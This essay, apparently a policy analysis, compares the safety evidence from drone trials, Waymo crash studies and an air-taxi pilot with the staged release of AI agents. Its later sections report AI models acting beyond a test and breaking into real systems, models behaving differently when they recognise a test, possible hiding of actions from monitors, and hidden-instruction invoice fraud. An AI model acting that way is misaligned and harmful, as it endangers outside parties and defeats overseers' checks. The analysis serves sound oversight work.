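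The DMV treated the omission itself as a danger because it kept officials from judging quickly whether the cars were safe. Staged permits depend on such disclosure, and the company usually holds the best evidence. Companies' crash narratives can also mislead in milder ways. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the narratives that companies file under the federal order. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model reached that conclusion from the narrative in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events. In about 18 percent of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative never mentioned the airbag, so the model judged the crash too minor for a police report.

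### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The IIHS study, released in July 2026, is more independent, although it still relies on Waymo for the mileage. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents because many were duplicates. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and events such as running over small debris, which left 736 crashes.

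Most of these were very minor, because companies then had to report almost any contact. People often don't call the police even after a real crash, so the researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver. They compared the rate of these 64 crashes over about 50 million miles with the rate of police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

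| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes. For all four cities together, the 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 25 to 40 percent of the human rate.

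The main criticism of this method, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it depends on their judgment about what a person would have reported. But that judgment would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes instead of 64. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they considered too minor, or nearly half.

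Two other ways of counting suggest a much smaller error. The federal reports mention some police involvement in roughly 180 of the 736 crashes, about 13 percent more than the 159 the researchers counted. Jang's language model, applying a similar standard to the same kind of crashes, counted about a quarter more. Either correction would leave Waymo's rate more than 60 percent below the human rate, if the errors were spread evenly between companies.

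The human benchmark is less certain than it appears in the table. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71. Waymo raises its benchmark by almost half to account for unreported injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are often dense areas where people crash more. The weighting is reasonable, since a car that works downtown shouldn't be compared with suburban drivers, but it makes the size of the improvement depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. The improvement itself is more certain, because Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 47 percent below the lower benchmark.

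Injuries are also harder to compare because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82 percent rarer than in its benchmark. This is good evidence that empty cars don't account for the whole improvement, though they may account for some of it.

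Some critics also consider the average human driver too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) took this view in its headline on the IIHS study. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

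### Why the car record supports more

The most obvious advantage is the amount of driving, but it is just as important that ordinary crashes are common enough to count. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the distance Waymo covered, so researchers could estimate Waymo's crash rate directly, with a range of uncertainty. The drone programs have flight totals but no published count of minor accidents, so their data support only an upper limit on the risk of harm.

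Knowing the distance driven can also change how a trend looks. The 2026 analysis of automated-vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that the monthly count rose slightly while the rate per mile fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically significant.

Human drivers are a natural standard of comparison for driverless cars because they use the same streets and have the same kinds of crashes. Drones have no equally good standard. A delivery drone replaces a van but could collide with a helicopter, which a van cannot do. An inspection drone may replace a crewed helicopter, where the crew faces most of the risk. The drone has no one aboard, so it endangers only other people.

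The Waymo cars in both studies also drove with no one inside who could brake, whereas nearly all of BEYOND's BVLOS flights had an observer. Remote staff can advise a Waymo car when its software can't determine how to proceed, so the record reflects the cars' performance with that support.

Outsiders can also check the work, because Waymo publishes its mileage by city and the federal report number of every crash it counts. The IIHS researchers could therefore calculate their own crash rate from NHTSA's public files and Waymo's mileage. The FAA's records have not made a similar check possible.

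The driverless-car record still has large gaps. It describes Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage, and a good result for Waymo is not evidence about Zoox or Tesla. It covers surface streets in warm cities with little snow. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, which makes the sample larger but could hide the effects of a bad update for a while, just as including old flights could in a drone fleet's record. Only crashes are reported, so near misses are left out.

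Deaths are rare, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. Its total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries, and counts 55 fewer of these crashes than expected from its benchmark, a 95 percent reduction.

IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system could not continuously monitor a large expansion. It took three researchers to read every narrative by hand for 736 crashes, and NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year.

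### The air-taxi pilot

A June 2025 executive order created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program. eVTOLs are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, and companies hope to use them as air taxis. As in the drone programs, state, local and tribal governments lead teams that include private companies. Autonomy Global's *Cargo Momentum* describes the program as lasting three years and modeled on both earlier drone programs.

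On March 9, 2026, the Transportation Department announced eight projects spanning 26 states, chosen from more than 30 proposals (Morgan Lewis' *DOT and FAA Announce eIPP Participants* (2026)). The project leaders are the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the city of Albuquerque, and agencies in Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah, according to Particle News. North Carolina's transportation department also led a team in both drone programs. The companies include Archer, BETA Technologies, Electra, Joby and Wisk (eVTOL Insights' *US Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy and FAA Unveil Companies Selected*). They plan to carry passengers and cargo, respond to medical emergencies and serve offshore energy sites.

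The air-taxi pilot program lets commercial flights begin before the aircraft have type certificates and before the FAA has finished the rules for them. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, calls this the program's defining feature. Like the drone programs, it is meant to gather data for rulemaking.

Each lead participant signs an agreement with the FAA that sets out its role, the planned operations and the data it will share (Military Aerospace's *FAA launches pilot program to integrate eVTOL and advanced AAM*). The data each team must supply therefore depends on what it negotiates. The FAA will be able to combine the results if it writes the same definitions into all eight agreements, but it will repeat the first drone pilot's problem if each team reports whatever suits its own project.

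The air-taxi pilot seems to have produced very few flights. The Transportation Department expected the projects to be operating by June 2026. In May, FAA officials told an industry conference that the agreements were signed but the detailed appendices on certification, flight standards and air traffic still needed work. They were aiming for a live demonstration by the end of the year (Zoldi, 2026, *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026*). The FAA appears to have published no flight results by early December.

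The air-taxi program improves on the drone pilot programs in some respects. Particle News reports that an aircraft must already be going through type certification to take part. FAA engineers will therefore be examining its design while it flies, which gives the agency evidence besides the flight record. The FAA also told the industry it wanted projects that could grow across several jurisdictions, whereas an earlier drone program consisted of local trials. It has also set up an Office of Advanced Aviation Technologies, which reports to the deputy administrator, as a single contact for companies. Drone teams had complained for years about dealing with several offices at once.

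The air-taxi pilot also repeats other faults of the earlier drone pilots. Participants pay their own costs, so companies will again have most reason to make the flights that help their business. The FAA chose the teams before settling the operational details, and part of the program's three years is going into paperwork. In its September 2025 notice, the FAA promised an "acceptable level of safety" and experience that would inform rules. These goals are about as vague as the first drone pilot's aim of "sufficient flight experience".

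Jessica Jones, who heads the new office, told the conference that public acceptance was a stubborn obstacle and that the program was part of the FAA's answer. This second purpose could interfere with the first, informing rules, because regulators sometimes need difficult flights, while a flight meant to win people over should take place in good weather on an easy route.

The number of flights alone will not show whether air taxis are safe either. Even if the eight teams completed as many flights as the first drone pilot program without hurting anyone, the risk could still be far too high for aircraft carrying passengers.

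### What made a record usable

| | BEYOND | Driverless cars | Air-taxi pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of activity | Flight totals, but an unreliable count of flights without observers | Driverless miles by city, from Waymo only | Set by each agreement |
| Accidents | Reported to the FAA, apparently unpublished | Public crash reports, required by law | Set by each agreement |
| Standard of comparison | None agreed | Human drivers in the same areas | None announced |
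| Human supervision | An observer on nearly every BVLOS flight | No driver in the car, remote help available | Differs between aircraft |

The size of a dataset mattered less than whether its accident and activity counts covered the same operations. Cruise had enough driverless crashes to study but no mileage to compare them with. BEYOND had plenty of BVLOS flights but no reliable count of those flown without observers, the flights that mattered most for Part 108. Waymo's record works because its crash and mileage figures both cover driverless cars in named cities over the same years.

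Even then, the labels can be misleading. In federal crash reports, Waymo lists the operator on a driverless trip as "none," while Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that counting only the crashes marked "none" would leave 455 from Waymo and one from any other company. The FAA had a similar problem when it wrongly recorded observers on one operator's flights, and neither agency could have fixed its problem by collecting more reports.

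Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone using operating data to compare systems first state what was measured, over how much activity, under which conditions and against what baseline. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to fill a small gap in the driverless-car data by requiring mileage by month and place, separated by whether a person was supervising. The agency could add this requirement when it turns its crash-reporting order into a regulation, as it plans to do. The FAA could ask for equivalent data in its air-taxi appendices before most of the flights take place.

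## What the drone record implies for releasing AI agents in stages

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, with little or no human approval of each step. Governments and developers have begun to treat AI systems, including agents, much as the FAA treated drones. They allow limited use, watch what happens, and then decide whether to allow more. This approach, usually called staged deployment, depends on each stage producing evidence good enough to justify the next, and the drone programs often failed to produce such evidence.

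### Sandboxes for AI

The legal version of a first stage is a regulatory sandbox. The EU's AI Act defines one as a controlled framework in which companies can develop and test an AI system "for a limited time under regulatory supervision", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Testing may take place in real-world conditions. Each participant and the authority agree on a plan that sets the timetable, methods and safeguards, so there is no standard length. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the draft rules admitted only systems that were not yet on the market or were undergoing significant changes.

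Participants remain liable for damage they cause, but the authorities cannot fine them for breaching the AI Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This is a smaller concession than an FAA waiver, which lifted a ban on the flight itself.

When a trial ends, the authority writes an exit report. Under the Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, regulators must take this report "positively into account" and use it to speed up the checks a high-risk system must pass before sale. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* explains that, under the draft rules, the report would not itself prove that the system complies. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. A company whose trial went badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably show better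 results than the trials as a whole.

Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. A year before that date, only Spain had one, with 12 high-risk systems in it, and 16 countries had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The EU has since moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. The law firm CMS reports that the EU's AI Office is also due to run a sandbox from 2028. Access to that sandbox is not yet guaranteed because nobody has fully specified the entry requirements, according to the App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). The EU appears to have published the detailed rules for national sandboxes in its Official Journal on November 11, 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law.

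The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, is closer to what the FAA did. It would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that stand in the way of an AI product. A waiver would last two years, and Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz proposes program to waive federal regulations* reports that a company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Applicants would have to describe the foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, they would also have to disclose publicly that they were in the sandbox and report any harm to regulators within 72 hours.

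Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went the same day to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs. Legisletter's *S. 2750* still listed that referral as the latest action in May 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

Cruz cites Utah as a model. The state opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020 and one for all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 added a program for AI, in which a state office can agree to reduce penalties or relax state rules for up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length.

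In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could issue them alone. This threshold is definite, unlike the FAA's "sufficient flight experience", but it is low. Even if the doctors found no errors in the first 250, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent.

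| Scheme | Length | Relief offered | What participants report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Set by each plan | No fines under the AI Act for following the plan in good faith | Results, which the authority turns into an exit report | National deadline now August 2027 |
| SANDBOX Act | Two years, renewable up to ten | Federal rules named in the application | Harm, within 72 hours | Proposed |
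| Utah's AI program | One year, renewable once | State rules or penalties named in the agreement | Incidents that harm consumers, and other information the agreement requires | In force since 2024 |
| Developers' own stages | No fixed length | None | Mostly what the developer chooses to publish | Common practice |

### How developers stage their own releases

Most staged release happens outside government programs. A developer typically lets its own staff use a new model first, then selected customers, then the public. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a section on how the company reviews a model before using it internally.

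Developers also stage access by subject. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and sends biology requests that its filters flag to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI (2026). The public can therefore use the new model for most work, while its riskiest abilities remain at an earlier stage of release.

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, reported in June on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

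METR (2026) evaluated the successor, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later. METR had ten business days of access, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A state transportation department in BEYOND was more independent of the company whose drones it was flying than METR was of Anthropic, but it had much less technical expertise.

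### Bills that would require approval first

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would give the government more control over the release of AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, so some developers apparently already seek approval, though no statute requires it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to do the checking.

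The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

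None of the three is law. As of mid-September, no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass by January 3, including the SANDBOX Act, will need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

### Approval hides some failures and records others

Most early trials of agents have a person approve each important action. BEYOND's visual observers had a similar role, and flights with them revealed little about how safe the drones would be on their own. Likewise, a clean record of approved actions reflects the agent and the approver together, so it reveals little about how safe the agent will be when the next stage removes the approver.

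When an observer steers a drone away from a helicopter, no one learns whether the drone would have missed it. An AI agent, however, proposes an action before anyone approves it, so a company can record what the agent would have done. If people reject 300 proposed payments, those proposals are direct evidence about the agent, provided that the company keeps them and finds out why each was rejected.

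Reviewing an agent's proposals still doesn't fully show how it would act without approval. A rejected mistake has no consequences, so the company can't learn from the trial whether the agent would have noticed the mistake, repeated it or made it worse while trying to fix it. Approvers also get tired. Checking 100,000 payments for 30 seconds each takes 833 hours, and someone who has just approved a thousand may not look closely at the next one. The company therefore needs to recheck a sample of what its staff approved.

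Every stage also needs a unit of exposure, which analysts count so they can turn a number of failures into a rate. Flights and miles were imperfect units for vehicles, but a flight is at least easy to identify. An agent can read a hundred files, send one email and make one payment in the same minute. If analysts count all of these equally, the harmless steps will lower the overall failure rate and make the risky ones look safe.

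The unit used to report an incident rate can make the same events look common or rare. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each run had involved 1,000 commands, the rate would have been about one in 4,800 commands. The run is the better unit because a customer gives the agent a whole task. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, since the model was working without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

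For most agents, the best unit to count is probably the consequential action, meaning one that spends money, changes someone else's records or is hard to reverse. Analysts should count actions taken with approval separately from those taken without it. They should also count the dangerous situations an agent faces, such as reading a document that contains instructions from a stranger, just as evaluating a drone's detect-and-avoid system requires counting its encounters with other aircraft.

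Other reporting categories could be adapted from the FAA's anomaly form. Crossing a geofence corresponds to an agent using a tool or account without permission, and a pilot's intervention corresponds to a rejected action. An agent's false account of its work needs a separate category because drones have no close equivalent. Safeguard failures also need their own category. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for bioweapons requests were off for 11 months of work with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges. A rule that requires reports only of harm, like the 72-hour rule in the SANDBOX Act, could miss a failure of that size if no harm came to light.

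Someone outside the company has to check the reports. This should be easier than it was for drones, because an agent's work leaves a written record, but the amount of text is a problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case in that set while gathering files to share with METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. It found no other case as serious.

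Outside scrutiny led to this discovery almost by accident. But in the wider search, an AI model from the same company did most of the reading, and it may share blind spots with the models it was checking. Records that neither the agent nor its developer controls, such as bank statements or a customer's own files, are a better check.

Even when outside reviewers can see a company's private data, the public may not see the evidence behind their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could help competitors. The FAA had a similar difficulty with proprietary flight data. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies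 to publish a few totals, such as the number of unapproved actions and failures, that disclose little about how the system works.

Finally, each stage needs a specific decision that its results can settle. Whether an agent is safe is too broad a question for any trial, but a company can decide beforehand which results would justify letting it pay invoices under $500 to existing suppliers without approval.

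### A payment agent after six months

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $500 each. Over six months, staff approve 100,000 payments and reject 300 that are wrong, such as repeat payments of the same invoice. Another 2,000, picked at random, go through without approval.

Auditors recheck a random 5,000 of the approved payments and find five that were wrong. That suggests about 100 wrong payments among all 100,000 approved payments, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 30 to 230. The auditors also check every unapproved payment and find seven wrong. They look in both groups for serious failures, such as obeying a fraudulent instruction hidden in an invoice, splitting a payment to get around the cap, or concealing an error, and find none.

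| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong payments the agent proposed | About 400 | 7 |
| Wrong payments made | About 100 | 7 |
| Serious failures found | 0 | 0 |

The record is good evidence about ordinary mistakes. Under supervision, the agent proposed a wrong payment about 0.4 percent of the time. At that rate, it would make eight mistakes in 2,000 unapproved payments, and it made seven. If it made 100,000 similar payments without approval, the company could expect about 400 wrong ones, costing at most $200,000. Staff would have caught about three-quarters of these, saving at most $150,000. Managers could reasonably decide that this saving is not worth 833 hours of checking.

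The record is poor evidence about serious failures. From zero in 2,000 unapproved payments, the company can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 670. At that rate, 100,000 unapproved payments would include 150 serious failures. Adding the approved payments would repeat the mistake of counting flights with observers as evidence about flights without them, even though it would appear to lower the limit to 1 in 34,000. To show that serious failures happen less than once in 100,000 unapproved payments, the company would need 300,000 without a serious failure, which would take 75 years at 2,000 every six months.

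The record also does not justify a higher cap. The seven mistakes cost little because of the $500 limit, and fraudsters have more reason to target an agent that can send $50,000. New kinds of supplier would raise similar doubts.

The company can still expand, as long as it limits what it could lose if the agent turns out to be much worse than it looks. It could write the following rule before the trial starts. Unapproved payments may rise from 2,000 to at most 10,000 over the next six months if:

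- an outside auditor has compared all 2,000 with bank and supplier records and found no more than 12 wrong payments;
- nobody has found a serious failure in either group, including an attempt that an approver stopped;
- the agent has resisted the fraud in all of 300 test invoices that contain hidden instructions;
- the model, its instructions and its tools have stayed the same throughout;
- the next stage keeps the $500 cap and the same kinds of supplier and invoice;
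- all copies of the agent together can spend no more than $30,000 a day without approval.

If any condition fails, every payment needs approval again. The permission also ends after six months unless the company checks the results and renews it.

The limit of 12 mistakes assumes that a 1 percent error rate is too high. An agent with that rate would make about 20 mistakes in 2,000 payments and would have only a 4 percent chance of passing. An agent with an error rate of 0.4 percent would pass about 94 percent of the time. The 300 fraudulent invoices test the agent against a danger that might hardly ever arise in six months of normal work. Handling all of them correctly would put its failure rate on such invoices below about 1 percent.

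The daily limit caps the loss if every copy fails at once. If a shared fault went unnoticed for two days, the company would lose at most $60,000. After 10,000 more payments without a serious failure, the upper bound on the risk would fall to about 1 in 4,000, which could justify another modest step.

### Where agents differ from drones

Developers replace AI models much faster than companies replace drones. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. If the payment company had switched models after twelve weeks, only about 1,080 of its 2,000 unapproved payments would have come from the newer model, and the upper limit on that model's rate of serious failures would be about 1 in 360.

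A company can keep the same model throughout a trial, but it then gives up improvements, including safety fixes. Unlike a drone operator, it can also test a new model by giving it all 100,000 recorded invoices and comparing its proposals with the old ones, in perhaps a day. This would catch many new mistakes, but it would not show how the model behaves once suppliers answer its emails or its own actions change what happens next. For the most capable models, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes assessing a whole company periodically as more promising than assessing each model once at release. That would suit AI, because a company's procedures last longer than its models.

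Copies of an agent can also fail together, as Amazon's drones did, but thousands of copies may be running when an update goes wrong, or may all read the same malicious web page. When failures are linked in this way, the number of actions overstates how much evidence the company has. If the 2,000 unapproved payments went to 40 suppliers, and the agent either handled a supplier correctly every time or failed every time, the company would have only 40 independent trials.

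A developer can update a few copies of an agent first and stop all of them from one place, which is easier than landing a fleet of drones. Limits on total spending help even when nobody understands the fault. They do less for harms that cannot be reversed, such as publishing private data.

Agents' tasks are also more open-ended than drones'. A delivery drone flies between two points, but an agent that has to settle an unpaid invoice might email the supplier, change its bank details or ask another agent for help. A company can approve particular tools and actions instead of a general goal. This makes the evidence more relevant, but the agent loses some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

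Drone tests and AI tests can also differ in where the harm occurs. The two Amazon drones that fell at Pendleton landed on a test range. In AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, the model's actions reached people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and has since changed that practice. In the four cases Anthropic found in its own records, the testers meant to keep the models offline and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

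Those failures are partly an argument for better isolation, which engineers can check before a test begins. All four came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so fixing that partner's procedures might have prevented them. But testers cannot learn how an agent would treat real suppliers or customers if it is completely cut off from the world. Staged trials of useful agents will usually put some outsiders at risk, as drone trials did to people on the ground.

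The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this among its limitations and notes that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A drone's software works the same way whether or not the FAA is collecting data, though its operator might fly more carefully. If an agent behaves well only when it expects someone to check, more supervised trials will make people more confident without making the agent any safer.

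Selecting payments for human review at random is a partial answer, because the payment agent cannot save its bad behavior for unreviewed payments if it cannot tell which ones those are. It might still guess from a delay or from the size of the payment. Real work is also a more convincing test than an invented scenario, which is a good argument for small live trials. In the four cases above, being told that a situation was a simulation did not stop the models from breaking into real systems, and may have made them less cautious. Testers therefore have to consider that a test could make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

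### Evidence that depends on what a model can't do

An agent may get through the first stage of a release safely more because its capabilities are limited than because it behaves well. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low for the models it had in July. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

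This is a legitimate reason to allow a first stage. The FAA likewise relied partly on the low weight of small drones. But a drone's weight is easy to measure and stays the same until someone changes the design. A model's successor may be much more capable, and its abilities are harder to measure than weight.

If Anthropic's next model behaved just as well in testing but was better at hiding its actions from monitors, the earlier record would still be accurate, but the main reason for calling the risk low would no longer hold. The company would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument that METR found less convincing. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

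METR had already relied on limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The argument held for another year, but it appears to be getting weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

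*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. For example, METR failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. A developer may therefore not notice when its main argument stops applying.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than their criticism, because a reviewer in that position has more reason to soften a complaint than to invent one.

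When a permission depends on the model's limited capability, its terms should include that condition, and it should expire when the model changes or passes a set score on the relevant tests. For the payment agent, the equivalent is the $500 cap. The company knows when it raises the cap, but a more capable model might find a way around it without anyone changing the rule.

### Permission to experiment or approval before release

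Supporters of sandboxes start from the problem the FAA faced with drones, where the evidence for new rules had to come from flights the old rules forbade. Cruz argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs room to build "within a defined space bounded by guardrails". The chip designer Arm backs his bill because a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty, according to the committee's *WTAS*. The FAA's drone trials, most clearly the one in North Texas, partly support this view.

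Critics object most strongly to the SANDBOX Act's automatic waivers. The advocacy group Public Citizen warns that the act would grant a waiver if an agency did not act within 90 days, and would let the White House science office override an agency's refusal, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. Cruz replies that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else.

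His reply does not address the deadline. The FAA could spend 90 days reviewing a single document about a drone's design. If applications were approved by default after 90 days, complicated ones would be the most likely to get through that way, even though they need the most review time. A deadline would put useful pressure on a slow agency, but refunding the fee or requiring a written explanation when the agency missed it would be safer than automatic approval.

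Advocates of approval before release argue that learning from failures makes sense when each failure is small, as with a $500 payment or a drone in an empty field, but not when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Even one such failure could be intolerable, and copies of the model might already be widespread. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies.

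The main practical objection is that the value of approval depends on the capacity of the agency giving it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that an earlier plan's requirement for checks before release would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every advanced release. The institute suggested that government testing could work with only about five leading developers. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date and prefers competing private verifiers. These verifiers could respond faster, but they will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

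Approval and sandboxes suit different decisions. A government could require approval for a new model because of what it might do in the worst case, and still let a company use the approved model to pay invoices under a six-month trial. The trial could show how often the agent pays the wrong supplier, but no number of correct payments would show whether the model is capable of a catastrophe.

Prior approval would also have to start soon enough to be useful. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing models as quickly as Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5, it could produce six more in that time.
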